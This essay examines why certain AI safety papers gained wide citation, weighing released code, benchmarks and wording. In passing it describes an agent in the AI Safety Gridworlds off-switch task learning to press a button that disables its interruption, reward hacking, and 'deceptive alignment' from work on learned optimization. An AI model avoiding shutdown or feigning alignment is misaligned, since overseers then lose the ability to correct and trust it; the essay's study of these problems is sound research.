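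This result fits the hypothesis poorly, since people can only run software they can get. Heumüller and colleagues reply that most of the dead links probably worked when the papers first appeared. But authors who take the trouble to include a link may also write better papers.

Even a working link doesn't guarantee usable code. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (Zhang, 2019) examined more than 1,700 repositories and found that many were poorly written, undocumented and hard to set up.

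Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, drew on 255 machine learning papers he had earlier tried to reimplement without looking at their authors' code. The papers he had reproduced gathered citations faster, and so did papers with public code. A clear description may therefore attract citations much as public code does. However, Raff had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, so they don't represent the whole field.

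### Stronger papers may be likelier to have code

All of these comparisons have a selection problem. A confident team with a strong result has more reason to publish its code, and the strong result would attract citations anyway. The authors' fame can have a similar effect. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), a study of medical imaging research, reports that papers using public data had 60.8% more citations a year than papers using only private data, but it could not adjust for the authors' reputation. Somebody is also more likely to write code for a paper that has already attracted a lot of attention.

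In a 2023 article in *Information Processing & Management*, Donghyun Kang, TaeYoung Kang and Junkyu Jang matched 19,109 machine learning papers that had at least one repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with 16,833 papers without code. The matched papers came out in the same month and were similar in topic, number of authors and their authors' type of employer.

They also compared each paper with itself, before and after its first repository appeared. A simplified version of their model is

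expected citations in a month = exp(a + b + βR)

The term a is a constant for each paper, b depends on the paper's age in months, and R changes from 0 to 1 a month after the first repository appears. The constant accounts for anything about a paper that stays the same, including its topic and its authors' reputation when it came out. The full model also adjusts for publication at a conference or in a journal. If β is 0.2, monthly citations rise by exp(0.2) − 1, or about 22%.

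| Papers included | Monthly citations, with code | Monthly citations, without code | Rise after first repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.39 | 0.54 | Not estimated |
| Without the most cited 0.1% | 2.68 | 0.53 | 23.5% |
| Without the most cited 0.5% | 1.81 | 0.50 | 22.1% |
| Without the most cited 1% | 1.43 | 0.47 | 21.9% |

In the last row, papers with code had about three times as many monthly citations as their matched counterparts, but monthly citations rose only 22% when a repository became available. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other differences between the papers.

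The 22% is better evidence of a real effect than the raw gap. Kang and colleagues found no clear rise in citations during the six months before a repository appeared, and there should have been one if papers usually became popular before their code was released. After the release, the advantage grew over time. Their method can't rule out the effect of other events at the time of release, such as a blog post or talk announcing the code.

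The sample had 39,782 repositories, about two per paper, so people other than the papers' authors probably wrote many of them. The estimate therefore applies to the existence of code, whoever wrote it. It also leaves out the most cited papers, which may well include the more successful bridge papers.

A paper that would have had 1,000 citations without code would have roughly 1,220 with it. This gain is useful, but much too small to explain why some bridge papers spread so much further than others.

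### What came with each bridge paper

OpenAI announced the paper on human preferences on 13 June 2017, in *Learning from human preferences*. On 3 August it released the code, a program called RL-Teacher, with a post titled *Gathering human feedback* (2017).

RL-Teacher had three parts: a reward predictor that researchers could attach to any agent, an example agent with a choice of three learning algorithms, and a web page on which people compared clips. OpenAI said the system had under 1,000 lines of code, excluding the agents. Its post presented the technique as a step towards safe AI that would also suit other reinforcement learning problems whose rewards are hard to specify. A roboticist with no interest in advanced AI therefore had a reason to download RL-Teacher.

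Using the *rl-teacher* code still took some work. Its instructions call for Python 3.5 and a licence for MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the example run, training pauses until somebody starts on 175 comparisons.

At least one outsider, Matthew Rahtz, reproduced the method. In *learning from human preferences*, he used computer-generated preferences to train agents to move a dot to the middle of the screen and to play Pong. He then used human preferences to train an agent to drive alongside other cars in Enduro, one of the original paper's more unusual results.

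In November 2019, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety organisation, set up *learning-from-human-preferences*, its own version of Rahtz's reproduction of Christiano and colleagues' method. Cody Wild did most of the work of adapting the code for other research at the centre, finishing in spring 2020. By May 2025, 31 people had bookmarked this version on GitHub and seven had copied it to their own accounts, so it was not widely used outside the centre.

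The dates fit the hypothesis for the paper's early readers. Deep reinforcement learning researchers could download an official implementation within two months of the announcement, and it ran on the kind of simulated robots they already used. Code is a less convincing explanation for later readers, who mostly trained language models. RL-Teacher was of little use for improving summaries of news articles. Any code that helped these readers would have had to handle text, and they would more naturally have cited the later papers on language models for it.

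Code also goes out of date. Rahtz's version depends on the first generation of TensorFlow, a set of machine learning tools from Google, and needs Python 3.7 or earlier. Kang and colleagues found that papers gain citations when the tools behind their code become more popular. In April 2021, PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, accounted for about 61% of new implementations and TensorFlow for 13%. They estimate that a gap of that size makes a difference of nearly 8% in monthly citations. The 2017 paper became the standard reference for RLHF even as its code went out of date, which suggests that runnable code was not its main attraction.

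It makes little difference whether Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shared the code for their CIRL grid experiment. Having it would not have removed the main obstacle to building on their work, which was the amount of computation that larger games needed.

### Two safety benchmarks with code

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare their methods. It is a good test of the hypothesis because its authors expect other people to run it. DeepMind and OpenAI each released one for safety research.

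Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, argued that research often speeds up when the right data or test environments become available, citing the image collection ImageNet as an example. They wanted to do something similar for AI safety. Their open-source tasks take place on grids of at most ten by ten cells, where an agent can move left, right, up or down. The agent usually loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

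Four of the collection's eight safety problems match problems in *Concrete Problems*: side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and distribution shift. Leike and colleagues left out that paper's fifth problem, scalable oversight, because it was harder to turn into a grid. The collection's other four problems are about interruptions, absent supervisors, agents that can modify themselves, and other agents that may be friendly or hostile.

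Each task has two scores. The agent sees the reward and learns from it, but it can't see the performance function, which measures what the designers really want. In what Leike and colleagues call robustness problems, the two scores are the same, and the agent must do well in unfamiliar or dangerous conditions. In specification problems, the scores differ, so an agent can earn a high reward by behaving badly.

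The off-switch task is a specification problem. The direct route to the goal crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption.

Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour 13. On the direct route, an uninterrupted agent earns 50 − 7 = 43 and an interrupted one ends up with −100, so the average of the two is −28.5. The detour always earns 37, so an agent that maximises its reward will learn to take the detour and press the button. The performance function counts only episodes without an interruption, so an agent that takes the direct route and leaves its off switch alone scores higher, with 43 against 37.

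The side effects task, for which Leike and colleagues credit *Concrete Problems*, has a box in the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a spot where it can't move the box back. The reward doesn't penalize this, but the performance function deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden measure in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm can handle a goal it can't observe. They accept that such a test can seem unfair to the agent, but argue that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward.

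Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is closer to robotics. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it uses the MuJoCo simulator and robots called Point, Car and Doggo, which try to reach a goal without running into unsafe areas.

| | AI Safety Gridworlds | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and year | DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Setting | Small grids | Simulated robots |
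| Typical task | Reach a goal without causing a problem that the reward ignores | Reach a goal without entering unsafe areas |
| Measure of safety | A hidden performance function, different for each task | Costs for unsafe behaviour |

Safety Gym records these costs separately from the reward, which suits a common approach in safe reinforcement learning. Researchers ask an agent to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

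where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, d is a limit set by the designer, and E means the average over many attempts. If d is 25, an agent with a reward of 15 and a cost of 20 beats one with a reward of 20 and a cost of 60, because the second breaks the limit.

No known source gives dated citation counts for both Safety Gym and the gridworlds, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers them together as popular tests. Safety Gym seems to be a standard reference for safe exploration, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the paper that introduced it as one of two representative works on that subject. This doesn't show that researchers use it more than the gridworlds.

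If researchers use Safety Gym more than AI Safety Gridworlds, released code can't explain the difference, since both benchmarks came with it. More likely, Safety Gym suited methods that researchers already had. They could give an algorithm the costs, set a limit and rank the results. To work on the gridworlds' specification problems, they would first have needed a new idea about how an agent could respect a goal it never sees. Giving the agent the hidden score would defeat the purpose, and a rule written for one grid might be useless on the next.

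### Agendas and methods

A safety paper can be cited very widely without released code. *Concrete Problems* has thousands of citations, but it came with no code because it reports no experiments.

This makes sense for a research agenda, which researchers can cite as a motive without running anything. Researchers who claim to improve on a method need results from that method, so they have to run existing code or write their own. The hypothesis should therefore apply mainly to methods and benchmarks. It should not apply to every citation of a method, since some researchers cite the 2017 paper only as the origin of RLHF.

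Some citations of *Concrete Problems* may still be due to code that other people wrote a year later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* turned four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* into tasks that anyone could run, and a researcher who tests an agent on the side effects task has a good reason to cite both papers.

There is little evidence on how often anyone independently checks the results of alignment research. For a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie coded ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system as support for its central claim.

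With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. If 27.8% of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would contain no papers that did about 4% of the time. Navaie also coded the papers alone. A larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder is under way.

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The pilot supports this only weakly, partly because it is small. Its measure also misses any check done after publication, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has done yet. The paper on human preferences would probably have failed this measure too, although Rahtz later got the method to work on Enduro.

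## Vocabulary as an explanation

Machine learning researchers may also have cited the bridge papers because of their wording. Earlier writing on advanced AI used the term "superintelligence", whereas *Concrete Problems* used "accidents", "reward" and "distributional shift". Researchers could find such a paper by searching for terms they already used, and could cite it without seeming to endorse predictions about machines that outsmart humanity.

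The older terms put many academics off. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces them from I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay and the "Friendly AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Much later, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of people in AI safety as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion.

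### How the authors explained their choice

In Google's announcement of *Concrete Problems*, Olah called it essential to "ground concerns in real machine learning research". He also described the five problems as long-term questions that were "minor issues today" but would matter for future systems, so the new wording did not hide the older concern.

Amodei gave a fuller account that August in a podcast episode, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He said machine learning researchers had already studied parts of the problem, but in separate literatures, often tied to particular applications. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about AI systems smarter than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking, but wanted researchers to focus for now on systems like existing ones. He saw a "middle space" between their work and the machine learning research,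 and called his disagreement with the safety community "more tactical". He wanted problems that researchers could test, so that they could see which part of a worry was real and try again.

The response to *Concrete Problems* was better than Amodei had expected. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term concerns about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that they liked the paper because a researcher could "sit down and write a paper on" its problems. He was judging his own work two months after its release, but he gave more credit to the choice of problems than to the wording.

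MIRI had also tried to be concrete. Its earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* chose open problems that are "concrete and admit immediate progress". The same passage describes the eventual aim as aligning "smarter-than-human systems" with beneficial values, a kind of phrase that *Concrete Problems* avoided.

### The words in five abstracts

Two other papers help to test the explanation. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) set out a second MIRI agenda, this one about machine learning, in the same year as *Concrete Problems*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of new terms. The table compares the abstracts of both papers with those of the three main bridge papers.

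| Paper | How the abstract describes the danger or difficulty | Technical terms in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | "Accidents", "unintended and harmful behavior" | Objective function, distributional shift |
| Christiano and colleagues | The need to "communicate complex goals" | Reinforcement learning, trajectory segments |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | "Unwarranted risks", "value alignment" | Partial-information game, POMDP |
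| Taylor and colleagues | "Unintended consequences and undesirable behavior" | Objective functions, reinforcement learners |
| Hubinger and colleagues | "Mesa-optimization", a model whose objective may differ from its training objective | Neural network, loss function |

None of the five abstracts contains the word "superintelligence", so avoiding it can't explain why some of these papers spread further than others. The introductions to *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's machine learning agenda don't differ much either, since each uses "superintelligent" or "superintelligence" once. In *Concrete Problems* it refers to the extreme scenarios that Amodei and colleagues preferred to leave out, and in MIRI's agenda it is the title of Bostrom's book.

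Of the three main bridge papers, the one on CIRL is closest to older safety writing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and then turn to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A leading machine learning conference still accepted the paper, perhaps because most of it consists of definitions and theorems in terms the reviewers knew.

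Christiano and colleagues begin with tasks that are hard to specify, such as scrambling an egg. They also say one could see their method as an instance of CIRL in which the human can take part only by stating preferences. The two papers describe closely related problems in different words. The Christiano paper, which uses more ordinary words, seems to have had much wider influence, as the vocabulary explanation predicts, but it was also far easier to build on.

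### A second agenda from 2016

MIRI's machine learning agenda is a better comparison because, like *Concrete Problems*, it was written to suggest research topics, and several of its eight topics overlap with that paper's five problems.

| Problem | Name in *Concrete Problems* | Name in MIRI's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing cases that the training data did not cover | Robustness to distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |
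| Doing a task without needless damage | Avoiding side effects | Impact measures |
| Supervising a system whose work is hard to check | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |
| Pursuing a goal in the world instead of a good sensor reading | Avoiding reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals |

The last three matches are approximate, but Taylor and colleagues make the first of these themselves and say the underlying technical challenge is the same.

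Taylor and colleagues illustrate "inductive ambiguity identification" with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and ask a person for help. Someone who works on distribution shift would recognise this problem immediately, but would be unlikely to search for it under that name.

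If wording matters a lot, *Concrete Problems* should have far more citations than MIRI's agenda. *Concrete Problems* has between about 3,700 and 5,000 on Google Scholar, but no known source gives a dated count for the agenda. The agenda also came out again as a book chapter, Taylor (2020), in *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*, so a database might split its citations between the two versions.

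Even a large gap would have several possible causes besides wording:

- *Concrete Problems* had authors from Google Brain and OpenAI, and both organisations announced it. According to MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor presented the other agenda at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, and at a colloquium that MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute.
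- Taylor and colleagues deliberately chose broader and less explored topics, and spent less time on areas with existing research to build on. Their topics therefore had fewer researchers who might cite them.
- *Concrete Problems* proposes experiments for each of its problems.
- Some of MIRI's topics have no counterpart among the five problems, such as how to keep a system from having incentives to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources. These topics might seem speculative in any wording.

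The names made little difference to at least one reader in the safety community. Mallah (2017) compiled a map of safety research for the Future of Life Institute and acknowledged borrowing heavily from both agendas. Mallah already knew the field and didn't need familiar terms to find them.

### A paper that coined its own terms

Hubinger and colleagues needed terms for an idea that had no settled name. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for the settings that make a neural network perform well. Most networks are not optimizers, but training could produce a network that does its own searching, for example by planning ahead. In that case, they call the training algorithm the "base optimizer" and the network the "mesa-optimizer",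 from a Greek word they translate as "below".

The programmers choose the objective for training, but nobody chooses the network's own objective, which is whatever happened to work well during training. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The programmers give it

reward = 1 if it reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

but it would do just as well in training if it were pursuing

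reward = 1 if it reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

The two objectives agree in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent pursuing the second would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the network's objective to the training objective "inner alignment", and matching the training objective to what the programmers want "outer alignment". They worry most about "deceptive alignment", in which a network has learned what its training rewards and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

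The maze example is a case of distribution shift, and it has almost the same structure as the tank parable. In both, the training data fit two explanations, and the system may learn the wrong one. The new terms add a distinction that "distribution shift" doesn't make. The tank classifier fails on new photographs, whereas the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues coined terms such as "mesa-optimizer" partly to get away from the safety community's older vocabulary, as Amodei and colleagues had done by different means. Safety researchers had been calling such systems "optimization daemons", which made them sound like people. "Meta-optimization" already referred to systems whose assigned task is to improve another optimizer, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise from training on any task.

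If unfamiliar terms put readers off, mainstream researchers should have been slow to cite "Risks from Learned Optimization". No known study has sorted its citing papers or dated the first citations from outside the safety community, so the prediction remains untested. Other things would also have limited its readership. It reports no experiments, and whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, which are hard to observe. MIRI supported the research, and Hubinger and colleagues released the paper as a preprint and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two web forums where safety researchers gather.

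A machine learning researcher could understand the idea without the terms. In a 2021 interview with Hubinger on the podcast AXRP, Filan introduced the subject as what happens when a learned model "itself is doing optimization" and its goals differ from those used to select it.

### What machine learning researchers liked to read

A small pilot survey provides more direct evidence about readers. About 28 researchers, recruited from randomly selected authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021, read or listened to eight introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one on a scale from 1 to 7, and also judged how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

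They preferred *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, on all three measures. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard also did badly overall. In their comments, several readers asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear.

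These preferences match the way Amodei and colleagues presented their work, but they are a weak guide to citations. The readers were rating eight general introductions, none of them a bridge paper, rather than choosing references for their own papers. The introductions differed in author, argument and format as well as wording. Four were by people who had co-written bridge papers, and the readers ranked Steinhardt's first but Schulman's, Russell's and Christiano's lower. A better test would give one group an argument in the language of machine learning and another group the same argument in the language of superintelligence.

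The sample is also small. If ratings typically vary by 1.5 points between readers, the average of 28 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so small differences between introductions mean little. Everyone read the material in the same order, so an early introduction could have affected opinions of the later ones.

### Jargon and citations

Studies of other fields suggest that specialist language goes with fewer citations. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 articles on caves, which many disciplines study using their own terms. Articles with a larger share of jargon in the title and abstract had significantly fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the articles with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, and in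 almost all of them jargon made up less than 1% of the abstract.

The effect is statistically significant, but in a sample this large it could still be very small. A simple correlation of only 0.014 would be significant, though it would explain about 0.02% of the variation in citations. The figures for the most cited articles are more striking, but very few articles are that successful, and they may be about subjects of general interest that need less jargon. A more specialized article, such as one on the anatomy of one cave beetle, would have few readers however it was worded.

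By this measure, the paper on learned optimization does only moderately badly. Its title contains none of the coined terms, and "mesa-optimization" appears twice in an abstract of about 125 words, or 1.6% of the total. By contrast, the title *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* would be jargon to almost anyone outside machine learning.

General studies of jargon don't quite fit the bridge papers, which replaced one community's specialist terms with another's, as the CIRL title illustrates. "Distributional shift" is jargon too, but the intended readers used it every day. In some fields, papers with more jargon have more citations, although jargon nearly always goes with less influence on other disciplines. The second pattern is more relevant here because the bridge papers were written to reach researchers outside the safety community.

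### Forum posts and preprints

Safety researchers still write for two kinds of reader. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints on alignment. They used a language model to convert the title and abstract of each preprint into 768 numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so for these they used the first two to five paragraphs. They then reduced the numbers to a two-dimensional map and sorted the texts into five groups.

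Posts and preprints tended to occupy different parts of the map, with a gradual transition between them. Theoretical and governance work appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly in preprints. Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, three of the CIRL paper's four authors, were among the five most prolific writers in one of the applied groups. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, was the second most prolific writer in the group on theoretical foundations.

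The map can't separate vocabulary from subject matter. A post on decision theory and a preprint on robots would be far apart even if the same person wrote both in the same style. Comparing abstracts with opening paragraphs adds another difference, because an abstract summarises a whole paper and an opening paragraph may start with an anecdote.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a program to distinguish alignment preprints from other papers that those preprints cited. Given one of each, it picked out the alignment preprint 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstracts of many alignment preprints must therefore read much like those of ordinary AI papers. This could be because safety researchers adopted the language of machine learning for their formal papers, or because many of them were doing ordinary machine learning research.

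Not everyone in the field has found that language easy to adopt. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues. Common answers were that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they were too busy. Writing such a paper requires familiar terms, but also baselines, experiments and a sense of what reviewers expect.

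### What familiar words can leave out

Some people in the safety community worry that a paper written in familiar language can attract citations but no longer serve its purpose. A forum post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers and concludes that most of them come from people "playing the university/academic game". In this view, researchers write such papers to be cited by other academics, not to make a catastrophe less likely. The post presents this as an impression and doesn't measure motives, but the history of RLHF shows that a method can become much more widespread than the concern that motivated it.

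One reply is that shared problems matter more than shared motives. In the discussion of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the critic of its selection rules (apparently Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*) gave the example of mathematically verifying neural networks. Two early papers, by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues, found promising approaches that many academics then tried to extend. The critic thought this was clearly better than having a few MIRI researchers work on the same problem while academics ignored them. The compiler had already explained that "motivation" in the database's rules referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to help make transformative AI safe, not to an author's altruism.

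Amodei took a similar position in the interview with Conn. He thought many of Bostrom's scenarios were what side effects and reward hacking would look like in a system more powerful than humans. If so, research on current forms of these problems could help with later ones, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing it.

The reply works if a solution to the familiar problem also solves the original one. Taylor and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such a solution always will. They want methods that still work when a system is much more capable than today's systems, and they reject any method that depends on the system not discovering some fact or strategy. They also aim for guarantees such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

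Taylor and colleagues apply this standard to conformal prediction, a technique in which a classifier gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. That guarantee is helpful for many uses, but in 1,000 decisions about 50 of the sets would leave out the right answer. They call this insufficient for systems in which a single error could be very harmful. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and in real surroundings they often don't. A researcher who knows the problem only as distribution shift could reasonably publish the 95% method as a success, and would have no reason to look for the stricter guarantee.
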